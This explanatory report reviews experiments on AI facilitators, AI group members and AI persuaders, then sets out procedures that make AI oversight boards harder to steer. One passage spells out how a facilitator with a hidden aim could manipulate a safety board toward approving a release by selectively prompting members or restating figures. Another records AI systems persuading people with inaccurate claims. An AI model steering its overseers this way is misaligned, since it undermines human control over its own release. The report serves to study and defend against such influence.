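Consulting several models may be more useful for finding doubtful cases than for confirming a conclusion. Kohli's panel was wrong 37 per cent of the time when any of its models disagreed, four times as often as when they were unanimous. A board whose models disagree has good reason to examine the evidence itself, but it can't safely skip that work when they agree.

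## What have experiments found when an AI system joins a group's discussion?

An AI system can also join a group's discussion, either as a facilitator, which organises the discussion without giving its own view, or as another member. Three papers from 2026 tested language models in these roles with real people, whereas models played every part in the simulations by Arghal and colleagues. In all three, the AI system changed what groups decided or how closely they agreed. None of the systems had instructions to bring about a particular decision, so the experiments show that an AI system can influence a group unintentionally but provide only limited evidence about what a deliberate persuader could do.

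### A facilitator that sums up the discussion

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked 879 people in groups of three to divide real money among charities. In each of three rounds, a group considered three charities from a list of nine. Members each divided a budget on their own, discussed it by text for five minutes, then each divided it again. The researchers donated $7,200, and groups that agreed more closely had more say in how to split it, so everyone had a reason to seek agreement.

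In the first study, 204 people worked with facilitators built on models from three companies, and every round had a facilitator. In the second, each of 225 groups held one round without a facilitator and two with facilitators built on Google's Gemini. One facilitator mainly summarised, while the other watched for common failings and stepped in when it found one, for example by asking for reasons when members had agreed without giving any. The table shows averages per round in the second study.

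| | No facilitator | Summarising | Watching for failings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the Global Fund for Women's share (points) | – | −3.8 | −5.5 |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words from the three members | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the facilitator | – | 186 | 120 |
| Variance in messages per member | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Members' rating of how far they felt heard (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

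Neither facilitator raised agreement significantly, perhaps because the median group already scored 91 out of 100 for agreement after the first discussion. But groups did divide the money differently. With three charities, the average share is a third, so a fall of 5.5 percentage points is about a sixth of that share.

Parisi and colleagues noticed in the transcripts that facilitators often restated the splits members had proposed, including unusual ones. One member's figure then reappeared in an orderly summary, where it looked more official and gave everyone a number to start from. The facilitators changed allocations most for the charities on which people differed most, which fits this explanation because unusual proposals are more common when people differ.

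Suppose three members want to give a charity 40, 40 and 10 per cent, which averages 30. If the facilitator's summary repeats the 10 and members treat it as a fourth opinion, the average falls to 25. Counting the repeated opinion twice is an example of persuasion bias.

The explanation is incomplete because repeating unusual proposals should raise a charity's share in some groups and lower it in others, and these effects should roughly cancel out over 225 groups. One charity's average share would fall only if the unusual proposals were mostly low, or if the facilitators repeated low ones more often than high ones.

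Parisi and colleagues did not design the study to answer this question, and they call the steering analysis exploratory. Nine charities and two facilitators give eighteen comparisons, enough that at least one would fairly often appear significant by chance. The fall for the Global Fund for Women is large enough to pass a test that corrects for all eighteen, but the evidence is weaker if the calculation treated three people who had just talked to one another as independent. Someone should repeat the experiment with the prediction fixed in advance.

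Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made sure everyone was heard. The records don't support this. With a facilitator, messages were no more evenly spread among members, each group sent about one fewer message, and people felt no more heard just after a facilitated round than after an unfacilitated one. Parisi and colleagues call this an illusion of inclusion and warn that a group's satisfaction with a facilitator is a poor guide to whether the facilitator is safe or effective.

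### A facilitator that draws out facts

Dividing money among charities has no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether a facilitator helps a group decide well. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) used a hidden profile task, in which members can find the right answer only by sharing what each of them alone knows.

Groups of three chose among three candidates for a university post. Each candidate had ten attributes. All three members saw the same four, and each member also saw two that the others did not. The researchers explained that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, and paid a bonus only if all three members chose that candidate.

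The 138 groups that completed the task were split equally among three conditions. In the first, groups had no facilitator. In the second, each member had a facilitator whose messages nobody else saw. In the third, one facilitator wrote to the whole group. When new messages arrived, a language model scored from 0 to 100 how much each of three interventions would help: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, or an argument against an agreement forming too early. If the top score was above 70, the system wrote that message. It was not given the candidates' ratings or told which candidate was best.

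Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 per cent) unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5 per cent) with either kind of facilitator. The odds of success were 2.7 times as high with a facilitator, though the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 6.28.

The two kinds of facilitator seem to have changed the discussion in different ways. After adjusting for how much they discussed, groups with private facilitators repeated commonly known facts about half as often as groups without a facilitator. The shared facilitator's effect on repetition was smaller and not quite significant, but its groups revealed more unshared facts about the best candidate, averaging 2.3 compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator. They still left out more than half of the six such facts that members held between them. Groups with private facilitators revealed 1.9, not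 significantly more than groups without one.

Both kinds of facilitator also increased messages agreeing with a choice by almost 60 per cent and made more groups unanimous, whether they were right or wrong. The counts below are calculated from the odds ratios that Córdova and colleagues report for unanimous votes.

| Groups out of 46 | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
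| Unanimous and right | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Not unanimous | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Unanimous groups were right 65 per cent of the time without a facilitator, 70 per cent with private facilitators and 68 per cent with a shared one. The facilitators turned many split groups into unanimous ones, and unanimity remained about as good a sign of the right answer as before. Most of the additional unanimous groups were right. A few more groups also agreed on the wrong candidate, but that increase is small enough to be due to chance.

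A board that decides by majority might gain less than these figures suggest. If only two of the three members chose the best candidate, the experiment counted the group as a failure, although a majority vote would have picked that candidate.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave 281 groups of five a hidden profile task in which they had to choose one of three cities to host a sporting event. Each group had an AI facilitator, another participant in the same role, only a written reminder to share what they knew, or no help. Groups with the AI facilitator shared more information, mainly because the least active members contributed more, but neither the AI nor the human facilitator had a significant effect on the final choice.

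In the city task, every member's own facts favoured the same wrong city, so members agreed from the start. In the hiring task, members' facts pointed to different candidates, which gave them a reason to keep comparing. Unlike the facilitator in the hiring task, the one in the city task wrote every 90 seconds whether or not the group needed it, and had no instruction to argue against early agreement. Nobody has varied these features one at a time. But if a developer's briefing has left every board member leaning towards approval, the board starts out more like the city groups, and the less encouraging result from that task may be the better guide.

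### AI agents as ordinary members

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when AI systems join a group as equals. In each session, 24 participants, some of them AI agents, looked at the same abstract figure made of geometric pieces. They were paired at random in each of 40 rounds. Both partners described the figure in one sentence, then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. People earned more for higher scores. They knew that some partners might be AI agents, but not which ones or how many.

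| Share of AI agents | People in the group | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 0.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe three patterns, depending on how many of the 24 participants were AI agents. With three agents, descriptions became slightly more alike than in the all-human group, and the agents seemed to adapt to the people, though three agents are too few to be sure. When agents made up a third or a half of the group, people moved towards the agents' way of describing the figure more than the agents moved towards theirs, but the group as a whole converged less. When agents made up three-quarters, the group converged about as closely as with three agents, but in the agents' style, using words such as "triangle" and "square" where the group with three agents had used "rabbit" and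 "sit".

According to the paper, agents that made up a third of the group contributed 60.7 per cent of the final words. To calculate this figure, the researchers took each word that lasted to the end, counted how often agents and people used it in the first few rounds after it appeared, and adjusted for the number of agents and people. A score of 50 per cent would mean that agents and people contributed equally per head, so 60.7 means that each agent contributed about one and a half times as much as each person. The eight agents together would then account for roughly 44 per cent of those early uses, which is more than their one-third share of the group but less than half.

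The agents had this influence partly because they were copies of one model. Their first descriptions were much more alike than people's and changed less from round to round. A person who met several agents in a row saw similar wording from partners who seemed separate, like a reader who sees several articles that share a source.

To test the effect of persistence, Chen and colleagues ran two more sessions in which a third of the participants were AI agents. In one, they told the agents to keep their own wording. The final descriptions were 9.6 per cent less similar than with agents given no such instruction, but the agents' influence on the underlying ideas, relative to their influence on the words, more than doubled. In the other, they told the agents to imitate their partners. Similarity did not change significantly, and the agents' relative influence on ideas fell by 43 per cent. More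 persistent agents left the group more divided after 40 rounds, whereas in the DeGroot model a single fixed source eventually brings everyone to its position.

In a questionnaire after the experiment, people were less willing to adopt a partner's sentence if they believed the partner was an AI. In the session with eighteen agents, however, they were more willing. Yet people in that session agreed less with the group's final description than people in the session with three agents did. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have conformed because the agents' wording had become the norm, without being persuaded that it was better.

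These results rest on very few groups. Each row of the table seems to come from a single group, because the number of people in each condition is exactly what one session of 24 would need. A description that happens to catch on early can shape a whole session, and statistical tests that treat its members as separate observations can't rule this out. Every session also used the same figure, and all the agents came from one family of models. An abstract figure has no correct description, and the players earned money by matching each other. A board's members are supposed to find out whether a system is safe, so they have more reason to hold out against a norm.

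### How strong is the evidence from groups?

Córdova and colleagues provide the best evidence on the quality of decisions, because they assigned groups to conditions at random and the task had a right answer. Their result supports using facilitators, but it comes from 46 groups per condition and conflicts with the larger experiment by Alsobay and colleagues. The charity experiment provides stronger evidence of unintended steering than Chen's because it had many more groups, but it tested only how people divided money that none of them would keep.

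How closely people agreed did not reliably indicate the AI system's influence. The charity groups agreed about as closely with a facilitator as without one, but they divided the money differently. In the description game, sessions with few or many agents converged about equally, but on different kinds of description. The hiring groups became unanimous much more often with a facilitator, but half of the groups without one were also unanimous, so a chair who saw only one group agree could not have told whether the facilitator was the reason.

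### One-to-one persuasion

An AI system could also try to persuade each overseer separately before the meeting. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four studies, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. They did not know whether the partner was a person or an AI system.

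The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. They chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, they moved people's ratings by 8.3 points on average, and the AI systems produced a shift 4.6 points larger. In the fourth study, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and an AI system raised it by about 21 pence.

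The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they supplied. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the systems did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which partners had made things up. A listener who is persuaded by the number of claims may also count the same evidence more than once, since one test result can supply many claims.

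Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable. This is some reassurance about lasting changes of mind, but a board may vote a few days after a briefing, and the follow-up doesn't show how much of the effect remains by then.

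A second experiment, reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), found no clear effect on behaviour. It asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People rated ChatGPT's advice as much more convincing than human advice, and ChatGPT itself as more rational and trustworthy. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, but these differences were not statistically significant. The evidence that AI advice made no difference was weak, so a modest effect is still possible.

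Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI systems to persuade people, while Maier and colleagues asked theirs only to advise. The AI adviser affirmed what people already planned to do in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model the donation question directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was about £37, almost the same as for human advisers.

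People's trust in an AI adviser therefore doesn't show how much it will influence them. An agreeable adviser could barely change a board's views while making each member more confident in their own. If someone then gave the adviser a goal, the board would already trust it.

### Experts, stakes and hidden aims

Overseers know more about their subject than most of these participants knew about theirs, but this may protect them only a little. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and by 5.4 points among people who knew relatively more. Even the better informed were ordinary survey participants, so the result is weak evidence about specialists.

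The stakes in these experiments were also small, at most the £97 prize. Overseers deciding whether to release a dangerous system might check claims more carefully, or they might welcome more help. In the charity experiment, people who cared more about the outcome were less likely to prefer no facilitator, so higher stakes may not make a group warier.

Each group met only once. Over several years, a board might learn an AI facilitator's habits and correct for them, or it might come to rely on the AI's summaries and stop writing its own. Córdova and colleagues warn that groups could lose the ability to organise a discussion without help. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would keep persuasion from fading.

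The largest gap is the lack of experiments on a facilitator that everyone takes to be neutral but that someone has built to bring about a particular decision. Such a facilitator could promote that decision without arguing for it, by choosing whom to encourage to speak. Suppose two members of a board each know an unshared fact in favour of release, and three others each know one against. Each fact has a 30 per cent chance of being mentioned, or 60 per cent if the facilitator nudges the member who knows it. If the facilitator nudges all five members, the board can expect to hear 1.2 facts in favour and 1.8 against. If it nudges only the first two, the balance reverses, to 1.2 in favour and 0.9 against. The facilitator could also restate only the estimates that favour release, or argue against an early agreement only when the board is about to refuse.

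Researchers have recreated parts of this situation. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), groups held discussions with an AI agent that had a preference the participants did not know about. The agent was one of the discussants, and its preference was meant to resemble those people ordinarily bring to a meeting. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) gave an assistant a hidden incentive and manipulative tactics, but the assistant talked with only one person at a time. Participants rated its advice before and after learning about the incentive. An experiment closer to a board's situation would give the hidden incentive to the group's facilitator and use a question with a right answer, so that researchers could measure how many groups the facilitator misled.

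## Which procedures make a group harder to steer?

A board can choose how its members record, combine and discuss their opinions, although it can't stop developers from trying to persuade it. Different procedures protect against different weaknesses, and most have drawbacks. Researchers have nearly always tested them on groups in which nobody was trying to mislead the others, so evidence that a procedure makes such groups more accurate is only indirect evidence that it makes a board harder to steer.

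### Private estimates before discussion

The members of the original five-member board start at 10, 20, 20, 30 and 30 per cent, and discussion takes them to 17.5 per cent. If they write down their estimates before anyone speaks, the board has a record of their average, 22 per cent. A fixed source that brings the board down to 6 per cent over ten rounds can't change that record.

The board can go further and use the plain average of the written estimates as its answer, which gives each member an influence weight of 1/5. Lowering any member's estimate by 8 points then lowers the result by 1.6 points, compared with 4 points before for the chair and 1 point for each other member. A persuader therefore gains nothing by targeting one member over another, but one who can brief all five members still moves the board as far as before.

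The best field evidence comes from Estimize, a website where users forecast company earnings. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2020) found that users who looked at more public information before forecasting gave less weight to what they knew privately. Their own forecasts improved, but the group's combined forecast got worse because it contained less private information. Independent forecasts again produced a more accurate consensus in experiments that restricted what randomly selected users could see. Estimize began hiding forecasts from other users in November 2015.

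Equal weighting wastes information if some members know more than others. If the chair's evidence is four times as precise as anyone else's, the plain average has an error variance of 0.17v, where v is the variance of an ordinary member's error. The best weighting would give 0.125v. Members who never discuss their estimates also can't correct one another. In the experiment by Becker, Brackbill and Centola, groups in which everyone had the same number of contacts became more accurate by exchanging guesses, and *Crowd control* (2020) notes that sharing opinions can temper extreme ones even when the average is biased. A board can keep the benefits of discussion by asking for a second written estimate afterwards and examining any large change.

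### Letting the chair speak last

A chair can lose much of her excess influence by listening before she speaks. Suppose the chair of the original board stays silent for one round while the others state their estimates. She updates from 10 to 17.5 per cent, and the others keep their estimates because they listen only to her and themselves. If discussion then continues as usual, the board settles at 21.25 per cent. The chair's first estimate now has a weight of 1/4 in the consensus instead of 1/2, and the error variance of the consensus is 0.203v, almost as low as the 0.20v of a plain average.

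This works only if the chair changes her mind before speaking. If she listens but then announces her original 10 per cent, the board still ends at 17.5.

*A Laboratory Test of Some Implications of Janis's Groupthink Hypothesis* (Flowers, 1977) compared leaders trained to hold back their own views and invite others' views with leaders who announced a preferred solution at the start. Teams with the more open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. The training changed several habits at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the leader speaking late.

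### The Delphi method

The Delphi method replaces open discussion with rounds of written questions. Participants answer anonymously, a facilitator reports the group's combined answers, and everyone can then revise their own. i2Insights' *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis* (2026) explains that anonymity reduces social pressure and dominance, and that the method combines judgements without forcing people to agree.

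Suppose the facilitator tells the five-member board that its average estimate is 22 per cent, and each member moves halfway towards it. Their estimates become 16, 21, 21, 26 and 26, and the average is still 22. The members don't know which estimate is the chair's, so they can't give it extra weight.

*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the experiments on Delphi's accuracy. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of first answers in twelve studies and less accurate in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beat other structured procedures.

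However, the method gives the facilitator great power. OTexts' *The Delphi method* points out that participants don't meet, so the facilitator is responsible for passing on important information. *Crowd control* tested ways of selecting which earlier estimates people saw, to correct a known bias in their judgements. A facilitator who wanted a particular decision could use similar selection to introduce a bias.

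The rule for ending the process also matters. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* reviews 287 studies that sought consensus and reports that 81 per cent defined it as a percentage of participants in agreement. If a board continues until enough members agree, dissenters can end the process only by giving in. Fixing the number of rounds in advance avoids this. Anonymity may be hard to preserve among five people who know one another's opinions and writing.

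### Medians and trimmed means

Neither anonymity nor equal weighting stops a member who has decided to mislead the others. A board can limit that member's effect by using the median (the middle estimate) or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest estimates and averages the rest. The table shows the results for the five-member board, in per cent.

| Written estimates | Average | Average of the middle three | Median |
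|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 20, 30, 30 (honest) | 22 | 23.3 | 20 |
| One member at 30 says 0 | 16 | 16.7 | 20 |
| One member at 30 says 100 | 36 | 23.3 | 20 |
| Both members at 30 say 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

One dishonest member can move the median no further than the next honest estimate, however extreme the claim. Two can move it further, and three control it completely.

The same idea improves the Delphi method. Suppose one of the members at 20 per cent answers 0 in every round, and the others keep moving halfway towards the reported average. That average starts at 18 per cent and falls to about 13 after three revisions. If the facilitator reports the median instead, it stays at 20, and the four honest members converge on it.

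A majority vote already works like a median. If a board approves a release when most members put the failure rate at 15 per cent or lower, it approves when the median estimate is 15 per cent or lower. But members usually vote after discussion, when a fixed source may have moved everyone's estimates. Taking the median protects a board much better if members write down their estimates before the discussion.

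Medians and trimmed means discard information when everyone is honest. If errors are independent and follow a bell curve with variance v, the median of five estimates has an error variance of about 0.29v and the average of the middle three about 0.23v, compared with 0.20v for the plain average. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) compared such methods on twelve datasets. The median had a larger error than the plain average in ten, and a mean that left out the top and bottom tenths had a larger error in seven. The questions covered topics such as calories, prices and trivia, and no persuader was involved, so the data show how much accuracy these methods lose but not how well they protect against a persuader.

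The drawback of using the median is greatest when one member has found something important. If four members estimate 10, 20, 20 and 30 per cent and the fifth has discovered a flaw that puts the rate at 90, the average is 34 but the median is still 20. A rule that ignores a stubborn liar also ignores a well-informed member who refuses to give way. A board that calculates both figures can treat a large gap between them as a reason to examine the outlying member's evidence.

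### Rules that stop an opinion from spreading

Instead of changing how the board combines its estimates, members could change how they respond to one another. Amir and colleagues looked for a small modification of the DeGroot rule that would stop a single fixed source from taking over. Let y be the average opinion of the people a member listens to, and let ε be a small tolerance. Then

new opinion = y + ε if her opinion was above y + ε

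new opinion = y − ε if her opinion was below y − ε

otherwise, no change.

So she moves only far enough to come within ε of the average. (For technical reasons, the rule starts from her opinion two rounds earlier.) *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (Amir, Arieli and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the work, calls this the status quo-biased rule. The granular rule in the title is similar, but members round the average to the nearest point on a grid, such as a whole percentage.

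Suppose people sit in a long line and each listens to the person on either side. Everyone initially estimates the failure rate at 20 per cent, except for a source at one end that always reports zero. Under the DeGroot rule, everyone's estimate eventually falls to zero. If ε is 1 percentage point, the three people nearest the source settle at 8, 14 and 18 per cent, and everyone else stays at 20. The person at 14 stops because her neighbours average 13, which is within ε of her own estimate.

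Reducing the tolerance ε to 0.2 lets the source affect nine people instead of three. But a smaller ε also lets people with honest differences average them more fully, so it improves accuracy while weakening protection. A coarser grid, like a larger ε, strengthens protection but reduces accuracy.

Amir and colleagues' theorem guarantees that, for any desired accuracy and probability of success, some grid is fine enough for everyone beyond a certain distance from the rule-breakers to get that close to the truth with that probability. The rule-breakers may say anything within a fixed range and change it as they like. A limited number of them can mislead only a limited number of people, however large the network becomes. In a simulation with a hundred rows of a hundred people, one stubborn participant affected only those nearby under the granular rule, but the effect had no such limit under the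 ordinary rule.

This requires the members' starting errors to be independent, bounded and zero on average, and everyone except the rule-breakers to follow the rule. There must be a fixed limit on how many contacts anyone has. The network must also spread out slowly, meaning that for every positive α, the number of people within r steps of anyone is smaller than exp(r^α) once r is large enough. A flat grid meets this condition, but a tree that keeps branching doesn't.

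Amir and colleagues state that their results don't cover finite networks in which everyone is close together, and almost any board is such a network. Suppose the five members have settled at 17.5 per cent and then all start giving a tenth of their attention to a source at zero. With a tolerance of 1 point, they stop at 10 per cent instead of falling to zero, but that is still well below an approval threshold of 15. The theorem is more useful for a large organisation or a public consultation than for the board.

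### Keeping a record of sources

Even when members make their estimates privately, the same evidence can still be counted several times, as when two board members rely on one consultant's report. A written record of where each figure came from lets a clerk find the overlap and count the report once. The record has to show who gave the member each document and which test or data the document is based on, so that ten documents restating one test result count as one piece of evidence.

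Enke and Zimmermann's results suggest that pointing out overlap helps, but participants in Yousif and colleagues' study often failed to discount a shared source even when they had noticed it. Someone should therefore use the record to work out how many independent findings the board has, instead of filing it as an appendix. Both studies tested individuals, so the benefit for a committee is an inference.

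Tracing sources takes staff time, and it can't settle every case. A developer could commission five separate tests that all miss the same flaw. The record would correctly list five tests, but because their errors are related, someone would have to judge how much evidence they provide together.

### Asking members to predict one another's answers

Statistical methods can correct for shared information even when nobody knows exactly who relied on what. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, ask each person for two figures: their own estimate and a prediction of the average estimate that everyone else will give. People know that their colleagues have seen the shared information but don't know what private evidence they have, so their predictions lean more heavily on what is shared. The difference between the two averages shows which way the private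 evidence points. Palley and Soll call their correction pivoting. Its simplest form, the minimal pivot, is

corrected estimate = average estimate + (average estimate − average prediction).

Suppose all five members read a briefing that puts the failure rate at 10 per cent. Each also has private evidence as precise as the briefing, so her estimate is halfway between the two figures. That estimate is also her best guess of the figure her colleagues' private evidence suggests, so she predicts that their average estimate will be halfway between her own and 10 per cent.

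| | Private evidence | Own estimate | Prediction of the others' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 20 | 15 | 12.5 |
| Member 2 | 25 | 17.5 | 13.75 |
| Member 3 | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| Member 4 | 35 | 22.5 | 16.25 |
| Member 5 | 40 | 25 | 17.5 |
| Average | 30 | 20 | 15 |

The plain average is 20 per cent, which gives the briefing half of the total weight. The minimal pivot gives 20 + (20 − 15) = 25 per cent. The Bayesian benchmark, which counts the briefing as one of six equally good pieces of evidence, gives 26.7 per cent. Over many such questions, the error variance would be 0.30v for the plain average, 0.175v for the minimal pivot and 0.167v for the best possible pooling.

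Rilling proposes a stronger version, the neutral pivot, which doubles the correction and would give 30 per cent here. He proves that, in his model, this is the strongest correction of its kind that does at least as well as the plain average in large crowds, measured by expected squared error, for any mix of shared and private information. In this example its error variance is 0.20v, so a board of five would do better with the milder version.

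The minimal pivot had a smaller error than the plain average in all twelve of Rilling's data sets. The improvement ranged from less than 1 per cent for some basketball forecasts to 29 per cent in a coin-flipping experiment. These crowds had between 46 and 165 members, and a small board's predictions would be much noisier. Palley and Soll found that the minimal pivot helped most when a coin was nearly fair and less when it nearly always landed the same way, perhaps because participants expected coins to be fair. Many safety questions concern rare failures, and the method may help less with these if overseers' estimates are similarly drawn towards the middle of the scale.

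*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses predictions to choose between answers instead of adjusting a number. Each person votes and predicts how others will vote, and the winner is the "surprisingly popular" answer, which gets more votes than people predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who correctly said no expected to be in the minority. "Yes" therefore got a smaller share of the votes than predicted, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

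Across 490 questions, including diagnoses by dermatologists and the prices of artworks, this method made 21 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. It did best on state capitals, with 48 per cent fewer errors, and made 14 per cent fewer on general knowledge.

Suppose three of the five overseers vote to approve a release, but members predicted on average that 80 per cent would. Refusal is then surprisingly popular, because it has 40 per cent of the votes instead of the expected 20. A single vote changes the share by 20 points, so the result could easily be due to chance. Overruling a majority because of members' guesses about one another would also be hard to justify. A board could more safely treat the result as a reason to hear the minority's evidence before voting again.

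Both methods give a dishonest member a new way to sway the result. Prelec and colleagues warn that someone could help an option win by predicting too few votes for it. Pivoting has the same weakness. If member 3 in the table falsely estimates 0 and predicts that the others will average 40, the plain average falls from 20 to 16 per cent, but the minimal pivot falls from 25 to 12. Prelec and colleagues suggest a scoring rule that rewards honest answers and accurate predictions, but that helps only if a member cares more about the score than about the decision.

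An outside persuader can avoid the correction by hiding how many members saw the briefing. If each of the five members believes that only she has seen it, and has no other reason to expect her colleagues to differ from her, she will predict that their average matches her own estimate. The two averages are then equal, and the pivot stays at 20. A source record could still show that all five read the same briefing.

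### Assigned dissent

Members who already agree have little reason to look for contrary facts. One remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the others favour. The arguments may bring out facts that only one or two members know and make it easier for someone with real doubts to speak.

Assigned dissent seems better than none but weaker than real disagreement. *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups whose members all favour the same option tend to look mainly for information that supports it. Including someone who really preferred another option reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate and found that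 the sincere dissenter led to more and better solutions than any of them.

A likely reason is that colleagues know the advocate is playing a part. His objections can bring in new facts, but the fact that he objects isn't evidence that anyone has found a problem. A board that has heard him out may also become overconfident, because it feels it has considered the other side.

Real dissent can help even when the dissenter is wrong. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hidden-profile task. Groups that began in agreement on a wrong answer hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began divided did better, even if no member started with the right answer.

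A chair can't order members to disagree sincerely, but she can find out who already disagrees by collecting private estimates before anyone feels pressure to conform. She can then ask the members furthest from the average to explain their reasons first. If the estimates show no disagreement, a devil's advocate is still worth appointing. An AI facilitator could play this role, as the one in Córdova and colleagues' hiring experiment was designed to do.

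### When one protection weakens another

Keeping members apart protects them from one another's influence, but it can help a persuader who gives each member a different report, as in the earlier scheme with five private reports. That scheme still works if members write their estimates alone after private briefings. The board can prevent it by requiring that every report go to every member, and by asking for private estimates only after everyone has read all the reports. Members will then share more of their evidence, and perhaps more of its errors, but they will know that they share it, which pivoting requires.

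Anonymity has a similar drawback, because someone who sees an unsigned estimate can't ask its author where the figure came from. A Delphi facilitator can reduce this by circulating reasons and sources with the numbers, although on a small board these may reveal who made each estimate.

### Tests against a deliberate persuader

None of the experiments on Estimize, pivoting and surprisingly popular answers, and none of the studies of dissent, included anyone whose task was to mislead the group. Amir and colleagues considered participants who try to mislead others, but only in a theorem and simulations.

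The Delphi method did badly in something closer to a real test. In *The Delphi Technique: A Case Study*, Cyphert and Gant (1971) asked people about the goals of a university's school of education. Participants first gave one goal a low rating. The researchers then falsely reported that the group had rated it highly, and in the next round participants, who had no way to check the report, rated it well above average. A facilitator would find it much harder to invent a result if the board published all the anonymous answers to its members after each round, because each member could confirm that her own answer was there and recalculate the result.

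The protection a median gives against one dishonest member follows from arithmetic, but how a persuader would adapt is untested. Someone who knows that a board uses the median of private estimates has little reason to plant one member with an extreme estimate, and would do better to sway three members slightly before they write anything down.

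## How exposed are the committees and boards that oversee AI?

Leading AI developers have boards or committees with special responsibility for safety, and governments have begun to add outside audits. The developers have published a good deal about who sits on these bodies and what they can decide, but much less about how information reaches them, so it is hard to tell how easily a persuader could steer them. Their structure gives some clues.

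### OpenAI's safety committee

In May 2024, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee led by four directors, including its chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Later that year, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were the chief executive of Quora, a retired US Army general and a former general counsel of Sony.

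The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In September 2026, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both the nonprofit's board and the company's, but he attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

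Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced AI models. In that role, he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal avoids a conflict of interest, but it probably also deprives him of a source of independent evidence about OpenAI's models.

Christiano brings open doubts to the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he writes that he does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The experiments on dissent suggest that a sincere sceptic is more useful to a committee than an appointed devil's advocate.

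### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, holds a special class of the company's shares that carry no right to profits but let the trust choose directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original plan, under which the trust would elect a gradually increasing number of directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic's seven co-founders will control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

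The trust's majority on Anthropic's board may not be secure. In DT Next's *Corporate experiment*, Harvard law professor Jesse Fried says that a board committee controlled by the founders can help overrule one of the trust's four appointments. That would leave the trust's choices with three of the seven seats. Fried said the change had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is governed.

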